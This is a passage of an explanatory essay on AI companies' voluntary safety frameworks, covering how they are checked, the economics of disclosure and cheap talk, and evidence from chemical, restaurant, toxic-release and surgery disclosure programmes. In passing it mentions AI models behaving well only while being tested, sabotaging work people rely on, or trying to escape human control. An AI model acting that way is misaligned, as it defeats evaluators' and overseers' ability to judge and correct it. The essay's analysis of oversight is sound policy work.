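# Public disclosure as a way of holding AI companies to their voluntary safety frameworks

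## What a safety framework is and what accountability requires

A safety framework is a public document in which an AI company sets out how it will assess and reduce severe risks from its most capable models. The company lists the dangers, such as help with making biological weapons, and commits to tests and protective measures. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and eleven other companies had followed by December 2025. They did so largely voluntarily, so it falls to others to find out whether a company has kept its commitments and to act if it has not.

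One promise in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the current edition of its framework, is to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report argues how risky the company's models are overall. Anyone can check whether Anthropic keeps this promise by looking at the publication dates. Its *Risk Report* (2026) is dated August 2026, so another should appear by February 2027.

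The same policy also covers models that Anthropic uses internally but has not released. If the company determines that such a model could pose risks well beyond those of any model it has publicly analysed, it promises to publish an analysis within 30 days. The relevant risks are sabotage by a model that people rely on for important work, and the automation of research. Outsiders cannot tell when the 30 days begin, because they run from a determination made inside the company about a model outsiders may not know exists. If nothing appears, they cannot tell whether Anthropic has missed its deadline, has looked and found no such model, or has not looked yet.

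### The parts of a framework

Frameworks differ a good deal in length and strictness, but some elements recur. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared all twelve in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and listed nine such elements.

Each company starts by identifying the threats it means to cover, using threat models, which are plausible paths from a model's abilities to a catastrophe. The most common threats are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Google DeepMind adds harmful manipulation and misalignment, meaning a model that pursues aims its developers did not intend. Cohere lists malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs, and insecure code, which are closer to everyday harm.

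For each threat, most companies then define a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger safeguards or further review. METR found such thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks. In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as METR quotes it, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk when it can give a novice (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in creating a known threat. The baseline is what that person could do with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model at this level until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. This is an if-then commitment, meaning that if a model can do X, the company will have safeguard Y in place or stop. A higher threshold, "Critical", covers a model that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat. At that level OpenAI requires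 safeguards during development too, whether or not it plans a release.

The company tests a model to learn whether it has crossed a threshold. In an uplift trial, for instance, researchers look at how much access to the model helps novices with a dangerous task. Anthropic ran such trials on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and also measured how well the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen. Seven of the frameworks deal with elicitation, the effort to draw out everything a model can do. The concern is that a cursory test would make a dangerous model look harmless.

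The safeguards come in two groups. One protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief who copies them can run the model without the company's controls. The other applies to the model in use and consists of filters that block dangerous requests, access rules for trusted users, and payments to people who report ways around the filters. Nine frameworks contain conditions for halting deployment if the safeguards are not ready, and eight contain conditions for halting development.

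A company's own staff decide whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards suffice. At Anthropic, internal experts draft the Risk Report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated member of staff, make the final determination. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company. The board and the Trust must explicitly approve the decision only if it relies heavily on a marginal risk argument, meaning an argument that the model adds little danger because comparable models from other companies already exist. The officer also makes the judgement calls on what the policy means.

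Companies publish safety information in several documents that are easy to confuse. The framework sets out the rules, and the company writes it before it knows what its next model will be able to do. A system card (some companies say "model card") accompanies a particular model and reports the tests on it and their results. Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports on a separate schedule, and they cover all the models it has released and some that it uses only internally. Their content overlaps with that of system cards, but in them Anthropic has to argue for an overall level of risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. The section on misalignment in the August 2026 report, for example, consists largely of eight numbered claims and the argument for each.

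A Risk Report must also record where the company's practice departed from what the previous report described, so an outsider looking for an admitted lapse would start there. Anthropic may redact the public version for legal, commercial, safety or privacy reasons, but it commits to disclosing that each redaction exists.

### From one policy to twelve

METR introduced the idea of such a policy in 2023, and Anthropic published the first edition of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September of that year, according to the company's version history. That edition consisted of if-then commitments. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research institute on AI governance, it defined levels of capability and the protections each would require. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put those protections in place before reaching the next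 level. The company still summarized its policy that way in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), before comprehensively rewriting the policy in February 2026.

The practice spread through the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. Sixteen companies had agreed to them, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Samsung, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, and four more joined later. According to AGORA's archived copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds at which severe risks become intolerable unless mitigated. In the extreme case, a company would not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds. A note at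 the end adds that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached."

The text is much less firm about who would do the assessing. The companies promised to be publicly transparent about how they carried out the commitments, except where openness would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. They also promised to explain "how, if at all," governments, academics and the public take part in checking whether a company adheres to its framework, so a company could keep that promise by saying they take no part. The measures under the heading on accountability, one of three in the text, are internal (governance arrangements, assigned roles and sufficient resources), and the commitments provide for no inspector or penalty.

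By December 2025, METR had counted twelve published frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Most risk management in the industry is still voluntary, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observe in the second *International AI Safety Report*. But a few jurisdictions, including California with SB 53, have begun to write parts of it into law.

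### What it takes to hold a company to its word

Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration at Utrecht University, is the standard source for the strict sense of accountability, which is the more useful one here. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which might be a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. People also often use "accountable" just to praise an organisation as open and responsible. Bovens's later *Two Concepts of Accountability* calls this sense accountability as a virtue and the stricter one accountability as a mechanism. A company could have the virtue without being subject to any mechanism. The mechanism matters more for a safety promise,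 because the promise is meant to hold even when keeping it has become expensive.

A safety framework can fall under Bovens's definition of accountability even if nobody forced the company to write it. The actor in the definition can be any organisation, and the obligation can be informal or even self-imposed, as with a voluntary audit. Bovens had European public bodies in mind, though, so the definition fits private companies imperfectly.

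Publication alone does not meet Bovens's definition of accountability. He argues that transparency gives a forum the information it needs but does not necessarily involve scrutiny by any particular forum. Posting a policy on a website makes it available to everyone but does not establish who may question the company or whether the company must answer.

Scholars have disagreed about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Some hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens includes consequences because the possibility of sanctions, even if nobody ever imposes them, separates being held to account from giving out information without commitment. Bovens prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because an ombudsman with no formal power to punish can be very effective at getting wrongs put right, and because bad publicity can end a career without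 any legal penalty.

Under this definition, holding a company accountable for a published safety promise requires four things. The promise must be specific enough to break. Outsiders must be able to observe the conduct it covers. Whoever checks that conduct must be competent and independent. And the company must risk some consequence if it breaks the promise.

A promise needs to be specific because a forum cannot judge it broken unless it rules something out. The phrase "every three to six months" does this, while "sufficiently minimize" rules out very little until someone says what would be insufficient. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complains that AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims about safety that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. This may not be evasion. Cotra points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether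 a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and Anthropic writes in its policy that it cannot yet give highly specific detail on which tests will settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. A vague promise still has some value, because a forum can demand reasons and find them poor, even though it cannot show that the company broke its word.

AI companies are harder to observe than many others because some of the relevant facts are dangerous to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the company's safety information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Even if we accept those reasons, withholding the information lets the company under scrutiny choose much of the evidence.

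The usual remedy is to let a few outsiders see what the public cannot, so much depends on who they are. Anthropic's policy calls for reviewers who understand how safety tests can mislead, for instance when a model behaves well only while being tested. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff. They also should not be teams whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on continued work with Anthropic and similar companies. An organisation that meets all these conditions is probably hard to find, because the companies control access to the most advanced systems. Anthropic also selects the reviewers itself, with the Trust's approval.

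A company could satisfy all four conditions and still be reckless. Procedural compliance means that a company did what its framework says, which may not have been safe enough, and a company that sets its own thresholds can make compliance easy. Anthropic makes the same distinction in promising a roughly annual third-party review, which will cover whether it followed its main procedures but not "substantive outcomes".

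### Five ways of checking from outside

Anyone can read a framework or compare a company's releases with its promises. The other ways of checking a company depend on access. External reviewers see what the company agrees to show them, and the terms vary. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, used only the internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic also shared extensive non-public data. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, but METR could disclose whether it had done so.

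Employees may see more than any reviewer; Anthropic promises to show its unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 of them. Regulators get their access through the law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes the model behind California's statute, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify the claims.

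| Route | What the checker can see | What stays out of view |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the framework | The promises, the thresholds and the changes between versions | The company's actual conduct |
| Comparing releases with promises | Release dates, system cards, Risk Reports, and any gaps in them | Internal models, unpublished tests, the timing of internal decisions |
| External review | Whatever the company shares, from a single internal report (Jurkovic and colleagues) to extensive internal data (METR) | Whatever the company withholds; for the public, also anything it redacts from the review |
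| Staff testimony | Internal documents, discussions and pressures, at first hand | Work outside the employee's own area; outsiders may be unable to corroborate the account |
| Regulators | What the law obliges the company to submit or allows officials to demand | Matters beyond the agency's legal powers or its technical expertise |

Of these checkers, only a regulator may be able to impose a penalty itself. A reader, a reviewer or an employee has to persuade customers, investors, the press or a legislature to act. Bovens writes that audit offices, similarly, can expose waste and suggest improvements but usually leave it to parliament to put pressure on the minister.

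## Why publishing a promise might bind a company

Most outsiders who check an AI company cannot punish it, so its voluntary promises bind it only if breaking them would mean losing customers, investment, staff or political goodwill. Economists worked out much of the relevant theory around 1981 while studying ordinary sellers who know more about their goods than buyers do. The theory gives some reason to expect companies to be open without a law that forces them, but less reason to expect them to keep their promises.

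### Why silence can count as bad news

The "unravelling" result is the hopeful part of the theory. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains it with boxes of apples. A box holds up to 100 apples, and the seller knows how many. He may not lie, but he may say as little as he likes. If the label promises "at least six", a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. If there is no label, the buyer assumes the box is empty. The seller expects buyers to reason this way, so he states the true number.

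The same thing happens with many firms. Suppose their safeguards score anywhere from 0 to 100, with the scores evenly spread, and customers pay in proportion to the score they expect. If no firm publishes its score, customers expect 50, so every firm above 50 gains by publishing. Once those firms have published, customers know that the rest score 50 or less and expect 25 from them. Firms between 25 and 50 then gain by publishing, which lowers the expectation for the remaining firms to 12.5. This continues until every firm except the worst has a reason to publish.

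In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), Milgrom proved a similar result for a salesman who may conceal facts about a product but may not misreport them. The buyer's best response is "extreme skepticism", which means assuming that anything the salesman withholds is very unfavourable. Milgrom points out that this is demanding for the buyer, who must be able to verify both the facts and a statement like "I have reported everything I know."

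If unravelling worked for AI safety, not publishing a framework would hurt a company, and companies would publish without any outside push. Frameworks did spread quickly, but several of the companies had promised governments at the Seoul summit that they would publish one, so it is hard to say how much the market contributed.

### Assumptions that fail for AI companies

*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of the research, lists eight assumptions behind the basic result, most of which fit AI safety badly.

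| Assumption | Fit with AI companies |
|---|---|
| Quality has one well-defined dimension | Poor: a framework covers several different dangers, and a company may handle one well and another badly |
| Sellers have complete, private knowledge of their own quality | Partial: companies know more than outsiders, but nobody has settled methods for measuring some of the risks |
| Disclosure costs nothing | Poor: some safety information would help malicious actors or competitors |
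| Sellers do not act strategically towards one another | Poor: a few companies compete closely at the frontier |
| Buyers will pay something for any improvement | Poor: much of the benefit goes to people who are not customers |
| Buyers are alike | Poor: a hospital, a hobbyist and a ministry want different things |
| Buyers judge silent sellers correctly | Doubtful: many users probably never notice what a company has left out |
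| Buyers know how quality varies across the market | Poor: outsiders cannot see how good the best and worst safeguards are |

Some of these failures matter more than others, as the imaginary firms roughly illustrate. If publishing costs a firm the equivalent of five points, firms scoring below 10 stay silent and the rest still publish, so a small cost does little harm. If publishing is free but half the customers ignore silence and still expect a score of 50, every firm below about 33 stays silent, because those customers overpay for its product.

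Firms' ignorance of their own results does more damage. If half the firms have never measured their safeguards, those firms have nothing to publish, and customers cannot tell them from firms hiding a bad result. The firms that have measured will then stay silent if they score below about 41. This is a problem for AI because a company can often say truthfully that good tests do not exist yet. A duty to publish might make the problem worse. Dranove and Jin cite theoretical work showing that compulsory disclosure can lead sellers to find out less. For example, a drug company that had to publish every finding on side effects might run fewer studies. A framework that commits the company to running the tests guards against this, as long as the company keeps that commitment.

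Dranove and Jin mention two further obstacles that apply here. The first is that disclosure can fail when the standard is unclear or is itself a product of the market it is supposed to judge. AI companies write their own thresholds, so readers learn little from "our model is below the threshold" until they have compared the thresholds. The second is that a seller may withhold a good result for fear of having to publish a worse one later. An AI company has particular reason to worry about this, since its next model will probably be more capable.

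### A promise cannot be checked on the day it is made

Even if all eight assumptions held, unravelling would apply to only part of what AI companies publish. Grossman restricted the result to statements that someone can easily check after the sale, such as the weight of a diamond. A doctor's claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world" does not qualify, because it is not detailed enough to verify. A company's report of last month's test results could qualify, since a reviewer with access could check it. But a pledge to halt development if safeguards are not ready concerns something that may happen in two years or never, and a company that does not mean it can publish it as easily as one that does. Readers therefore learn little from the pledge and have little reason to think badly of a company that has not made one.

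This makes the pledge resemble what economists call cheap talk. *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) defines it as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable communication". The standard analysis, *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), shows that a better-informed sender will in effect report only the range in which the truth lies.

Suppose, for example, that a company knows how much trust it deserves, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the public starts out thinking every value equally likely. The public wants to give the company exactly the trust it deserves, but the company always wants ten points more. If the public believed precise figures, every company would add ten to its own, so the public can't rely on them. It can believe a cruder report, though. Suppose the company can say only "below 30" or "above 30", and the public responds with the middle of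 the band, 15 or 65. A company that deserves exactly 30 would like to get 40, which is 25 points from both answers, so it does not mind which it gets. Any company below 30 does better with 15 and any company above 30 does better with 65, so none of them gains by lying. If companies wanted 25 points more than they deserved, the public could learn nothing even from the crude report.

On this account, we should expect companies whose interests differ from the public's to use broad phrases in their frameworks. An honest company that has no settled way to measure the risk may also be vague, and a reader cannot tell from the framework which kind of company wrote it.

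How much a framework conveys depends on how far the company's interests overlap with those of its audience. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture slides *Cheap Talk* (2024) explain that talk conveys nothing if the sender wants the same response whatever the truth is. A company that only wanted regulators to leave it alone would be in that position. Most AI companies probably are not, since a disaster involving their models would hurt them too. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) rejects both the view that such talk is never credible and the view that it generally works well. The *Cheap Talk* entry in the New Palgrave economics dictionary lists three ways to get more information out of a biased expert: more extensive communication, advice from additional experts, and a contract. For AI companies, the rough equivalents are regular Risk Reports, external review, and laws that make a framework enforceable.

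Grossman also considered qualities that nobody can check directly. A carmaker cannot easily prove that a car is well built, but it can promise to pay if the car breaks down, and buyers will be suspicious of a seller who offers less than a full warranty. An AI company could in principle promise to compensate the victims of a catastrophe, but its ability to pay is limited. As an article on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) explains, a firm has no financial incentive to take further precautions against damage beyond what it could pay for, and the victims bear the rest. The worst harms that safety frameworks address could easily exceed what a company could pay.

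### Keep, break or amend

The threat of lost business might still hold a company to an unenforceable promise. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) studied this case by assuming that no court will enforce the contract and that managers do not value honesty for its own sake. Under these assumptions, a firm keeps its word only if the future profits it would lose by cheating are worth more today than the one-off gain.

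Suppose, for illustration, that skipping a promised safeguard would save a company $100 million, and that its reputation for safety brings in an extra $10 million of profit every year. If the company discounts future profits at 5% a year, the reputation is worth $200 million, so it keeps the promise. If it discounts them at 20%, perhaps because it thinks the next two years will decide which companies survive, the reputation is worth $50 million, so it breaks the promise.

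Klein and Leffler found that a firm with no extra profit to lose will always cheat, so customers who want it to keep its promise of quality have to pay a premium. An AI company's reputation therefore gives it a reason to keep a safety promise only if some customers, investors or prospective employees offer it better terms because of its safety record.

They also assumed that customers share information freely, so everyone hears about every breach. This is unrealistic for AI safety, where outsiders can't see much of the relevant conduct. If we add a chance of detection, the company keeps a promise when keeping it costs less than the chance of detection multiplied by the loss if caught. Suppose keeping the promise means a delay that costs $100 million, and getting caught breaking it would cost $300 million. With a 20% chance of detection, the expected cost of breaking the promise is $60 million,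 so the company breaks it. With a 50% chance, the expected cost is $150 million, so the company keeps it.

Better monitoring may not be enough, because the company wrote the framework and can rewrite it. Suppose it can amend the promise openly and publish an explanation, and that the resulting criticism and staff unhappiness would cost it $20 million.

| Situation (costs in $ million, illustrative) | Keep | Break (expected cost) | Amend | Cheapest choice |
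|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive promise, 5% chance of detection | 100 | 15 | 20 | Break |
| Expensive promise, 20% chance | 100 | 60 | 20 | Amend |
| Expensive promise, 50% chance | 100 | 150 | 20 | Amend |
| Inexpensive promise, 20% chance | 10 | 60 | 20 | Keep |

A company will not keep a promise if amending it is cheaper. If amending costs $20 million, better detection will lead the company to amend a promise that costs more than that to keep, instead of breaking it, but no amount of detection will make the company keep it.

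We should therefore expect revisions to be more common than open breaches. A company that openly breaks a promise is certain to be caught and pays the full $300 million, when it could have amended the promise for $20 million. Secret breaches make sense where detection is unlikely, but outsiders will rarely hear about them. A public record with many revisions and few breaches would therefore fit this calculation even if many breaches had gone undiscovered.

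Vague wording costs the company even less. Suppose the promise is worded so loosely that critics could establish a breach only 4% of the time. Breaking it then has an expected cost of $12 million, and the company has no need to amend it. When drafting the framework, the company will therefore choose precise wording only if precision brings a benefit, such as a regulator's confidence, worth more than the $8 million that vague wording saves.

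A company can also avoid the consequences of breaking its promise by judging that its model has not reached the threshold. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher reports that Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's policy, has described pressure inside the company to do this, though he did not think it had made unreasonable calls. The article draws on tracking by the Midas Project, a watchdog, and sorts recent cases into evading the rules (OpenAI and Google), ignoring them (xAI) and changing them (Anthropic). Only one of the four companies is accused of simply ignoring its rules, which is mildly encouraging for the theory. But four companies are far too few to test it, and some dispute the accusations.

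Requiring a long notice period or the board's consent would make promises harder to amend, but some promises should be amended. A commitment that looked sensible two years ago may now tie up staff who could reduce risk more effectively elsewhere. Ideally, it would be easy for a company to correct a mistake and hard for it to abandon a promise because it had become inconvenient. Outsiders have to judge which is happening mostly from the company's explanation and the timing. A change made a week before a launch that would have broken the old rule deserves more suspicion than one made a year earlier.

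### Whether readers can use what companies publish

The chance of detection and the loss if caught both depend on people reading what companies publish and acting on it. Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil, who study transparency policy, argue in *Full Disclosure* (2007) that disclosure changes behaviour only if users can understand the information and act on it, and the organisation that disclosed it notices what they do and responds. The hygiene grade in a restaurant window is a simple example. A diner understands the grade and can eat next door instead, and the owner sees the empty tables and can guess the reason.

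Safety documents are much harder to understand than a letter grade. Milgrom modelled a sale in which the buyer can absorb only some of the data, and found that the salesman reports the most favourable items. Suppose a company has ten test results and its readers can take in three. It will report the best three, with scores of, say, 90, 85 and 80. A sceptical reader infers that the other seven scores are no higher than 80, while a trusting reader assumes they are similar to the three it reported. Ordinary users do not need to understand a system card if they listen to a specialist organisation that can read it sceptically for them.

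Getting customers to act on the information is a bigger problem. A diner who avoids a dirty restaurant protects himself, but a customer who drops an AI system because its filters against biological weapons are weak mostly protects strangers, and one lost subscription makes almost no difference. The customer might even prefer weaker filters if stronger ones sometimes block innocent requests. Investors, legislators and the company's own employees are better placed to act. An investor might worry about the cost of a disaster, a legislator can propose a law, and an employee can object or resign.

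The company then has to notice the reaction and see what caused it. It can't tell much from falling sales, since customers may have left over price or quality. The reason for a public resignation or a question from a legislative committee is much clearer. But the company may respond by publishing less, which is often cheaper than improving its safeguards. It may also improve only what people look at. Dranove and Jin describe theoretical work in which a seller who must disclose one dimension of quality invests in that dimension and cuts back on others. An AI company could similarly put its effort into the tests that journalists and analysts quote and neglect the rest.

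### What competition does to a promise

How much a company loses by keeping a promise depends on what its rivals do. A company that delays a launch by two months loses little if every other company does the same, but may lose a great deal if it is the only one. Oxford Law Blogs lists the possible rewards for being first as market share, better access to capital and perhaps even geopolitical leverage. A company also risks falling behind if it is the only one to move computing power and money from capabilities to safety. In the calculation above, competition therefore increases what a company loses by keeping its promise, but may not change what it loses by amending it.

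In July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht argued that frameworks on their own "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient", as Gallagher quotes them. They reasoned that training the most advanced models costs so much that companies depend on investors and suppliers of computing power, who want a return and will not tolerate safety commitments that get in the way of it. Even a company that starts out motivated by safety must then behave like any other business or lose the resources it needs to stay at the frontier. Hermle and Leicht also doubted that public pressure would make up for this, noting that Meta had published no framework at that time and did not seem to have suffered for it.

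The Meta example is out of date, because Meta has since published a framework. The main prediction has held up better. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it dropped the commitment to pause. According to Gallagher, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Still, "discarded" is too strong, because Anthropic gave up its most demanding promise but kept a framework and took on new reporting duties, such as the Risk Reports.

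Supporters of frameworks have always relied on more than the threat of a pause. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, an early essay in their favour, argues that even a preliminary policy reduces risk by "creating urgency around key protective measures". A filter against misuse, for example, needs researchers to design it, engineers to run it in the product, and sales staff to explain it to annoyed customers, who all have other work to do. A published commitment could give the person responsible for the filter an argument that these colleagues cannot easily dismiss.

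This can work even if everyone knows that the company would rather amend the policy than stop development, as long as the goal is within reach. In the table above, the company keeps the $10 million promise and amends the $100 million one. Hermle and Leicht could therefore be right about pauses while the supporters are right about filters. The remaining disagreement is over how much of the danger the cheaper measures can remove, which the economics of disclosure cannot settle.

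Publication might also make promises easier to keep by showing rivals what to copy. If several companies adopt the same safeguard, none of them loses much ground to the others. Farrell's analysis of cheap talk partly supports this idea. He studied firms deciding whether to enter a market with room for only one, and found that talking beforehand helped them coordinate to some extent, but that they could not coordinate fully if their interests conflicted even slightly. In a race for first place, the conflict is large. Companies may well copy one another's inexpensive safeguards, but published promises alone are unlikely to get them all to slow down.

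Lawmakers can also copy a framework into law, which then applies to the company's rivals too. The essay in favour of frameworks presents them as no substitute for regulation. SB 53 in California and the RAISE Act in New York require frontier AI companies to publish frameworks and follow them, and the European Union's Code of Practice places similar obligations on the companies that sign it. Hermle and Leicht were also sceptical of this route, arguing that lawmakers who start from the companies' own documents will tend to stay within the options the companies prefer. Gallagher similarly complains that the laws passed so far add consequences for violations but leave companies to write the substance of the rules and check their own compliance.

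## What disclosure has done in other industries

No study has compared AI companies that publish safety frameworks with similar companies that do not. The companies without frameworks are too few and too different to serve as a control group. Researchers have made such comparisons for chemical firms, restaurants and hospitals, where hundreds or thousands of establishments do roughly the same work and only some joined a programme or came under a disclosure rule.

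### A voluntary code for chemical firms

The closest parallel to a safety framework is Responsible Care, a code of conduct that the main American trade association for chemical makers launched in October 1989. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and over the 1980s the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. The association made the code a condition of membership.

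The code contains more than 100 management practices but lets each firm set its own targets. The section on pollution, for example, calls for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying how much, so a firm could in principle comply by using less office paper. Each firm assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. No outside party had to verify the report, and in the programme's first decade the association expelled no firm for falling short of the code.

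King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions: The Chemical Industry's Responsible Care Program* (2000), tested whether members of the program cleaned up faster than other firms. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996, belonging to about 1,500 firms, of which between 130 and 160 were members at any one time. They estimated how much toxic pollution to expect from each facility given its size and industry, weighting each chemical by its toxicity, and checked whether the facility polluted more or less than that.

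Members were already dirtier than comparable firms, and after 1990 they improved more slowly. The difference in improvement was small, about a ninth of the typical variation in firms' yearly improvement. It was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, a method that relies on the few firms that joined or left during the period. They therefore hesitate to say that the programme did harm, but are more confident that it did not make members improve faster. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half, and members did become cleaner, but their yearly rate of improvement rose by only about 2 percentage points after 1990, compared with about 11 for non-members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned public attention towards the firms outside it.

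The main weakness is that members may have differed from other firms in ways the data don't capture. If they reported their emissions more carefully, for instance, they would have looked dirtier by comparison than they were. King and Lenox also left out accidents, because they are too rare to reveal much about a particular firm. The study therefore doesn't show whether Responsible Care, which the industry created after Bhopal, made another such disaster less likely.

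By 2002 the industry had tightened the programme, replacing the old codes with a new management system and adding a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

### Hygiene grades in restaurant windows

Restaurant grades are the standard success story of disclosure, and Fung, Graham and Weil relied on them heavily in *Full Disclosure*. The evidence comes from Los Angeles, where a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens in November 1997. A month later, the county voted to make restaurants display a letter grade from their latest hygiene inspection, with an A for a score of 90 or more, a B for 80 to 89, and a C for 70 to 79. Inspectors had been scoring restaurants for years, but restaurants didn't have to show customers the results.

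Jin and Leslie's *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003) uses the county's inspection records from 1996 to 1998 and the quarterly revenue of 13,544 restaurants. Before the grades were introduced, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to changes in its hygiene score. When restaurants had to display their grades, revenue rose 5.7% at those with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell 1% at those with a C. Inspection scores rose 4.4 points, or about 5%.

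Restaurants' scores can rise without their kitchens getting cleaner. After grading began, an unusual number of restaurants scored exactly 90, and Jin and Leslie thought the most likely reason was that inspectors were overlooking a violation when a restaurant had just missed an A. They therefore looked at hospital admissions. Admissions for illnesses that almost always come from food fell by about 20% in Los Angeles, relative to the rest of California and to other digestive illnesses.

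This finding made the grades famous, but it now looks doubtful. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader had accepted it and were planning a randomised trial of grades around Seattle when they noticed that hospital admissions fluctuate too much to detect even a 20% effect reliably. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), they returned to the California data, extended the admissions records from five years to 26, and added the illnesses that doctors and laboratories must report by law.

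The longer record shows that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history hit Southern California in the mid-1990s, apparently because of contamination at one large egg ranch. The outbreak was already fading when Los Angeles introduced restaurant grades. Salmonella cases there fell by about 20% in 1998, but they fell by about 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants. When Ho and colleagues ran the original model as if the rest of Southern California had introduced grades, it produced an effect as large as the one in Los Angeles. The Los Angeles effect disappeared when they compared the city with its neighbours and corrected the model's assumption that foodborne and other digestive illnesses followed the same trend outside the city.

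Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that the decline still appears when Los Angeles is compared with central and northern California, though not with the rest of southern California, and suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. That is possible, but Ho and colleagues tested for such spillovers and found no significant evidence of them. Cases in those counties also began to fall before Los Angeles had graded any restaurants, so the effect on health is at best unproven.

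Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so their work gives no reason to doubt them. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study of San Francisco restaurants, offers some further support. It found that posting hygiene scores on Yelp cut purchase intentions by 12% for low-scoring restaurants relative to the others. A prominent warning on the worst of them cut intentions by a further 9% and made those restaurants less likely to receive a second one.

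Ho's *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), which covers more than 700,000 restaurant inspections in ten jurisdictions, concludes that New York's inspectors graded so differently from one another that the city's grades were unreliable.

### Toxic releases, and how much of the fall was real

Since 1987, American manufacturing plants above a certain size have had to report each year how much of each listed toxic chemical they release. A database called the Toxics Release Inventory makes these figures public but sets no limit on releases.

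Reported releases of the chemicals on the original list fell by 42% from their 1988 level, and by 50.8% in the chemical industry, according to government data quoted by the Mackinac Center, a think tank. But the plants supply these figures themselves. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared the air emissions that plants reported with the concentrations that government monitors measured, and found that large reported drops were not always matched by similar drops in the air. Some of the reported fall therefore probably did not happen. It is hard to say what percentage, partly because monitors also pick up pollution from other sources.

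It is hard to tell how much of the real fall came from disclosure. The rule took effect nationwide at once, which left no clean control group, and there were no comparable figures from before it. Bui linked the inventory to census data on individual petroleum refineries, used differences in state regulation, and concluded that disclosure may have contributed to the fall but was not the only cause.

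One clear benefit of the inventory was that outsiders could use its compulsory, standard figures to check other promises. King and Lenox used its emissions data to evaluate a voluntary programme, since they could have learned very little from the programme's own reports. They remark that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. Any errors in plants' reports to the inventory carry over into their results.

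### Report cards for heart surgery

New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for coronary bypass surgery in December 1990, and Pennsylvania began publishing rates for both hospitals and surgeons in November 1992. Both states adjusted the figures for how ill the patients were. Without that adjustment, surgeons could lower their death rates by turning away very ill patients. Suppose a surgeon operates on 90 routine patients, each with a 2% risk of dying, and 10 very ill ones, each with a 20% risk. On average, 3.8% of the 100 patients will die. If the surgeon refuses the very ill patients, the rate falls to 2% with no improvement in skill, and the patients who most needed a good surgeon have to look elsewhere. Statisticians can correct for this only as far as their records describe the patients, and a surgeon who has seen the patients in person may know of risks that the records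 omit.

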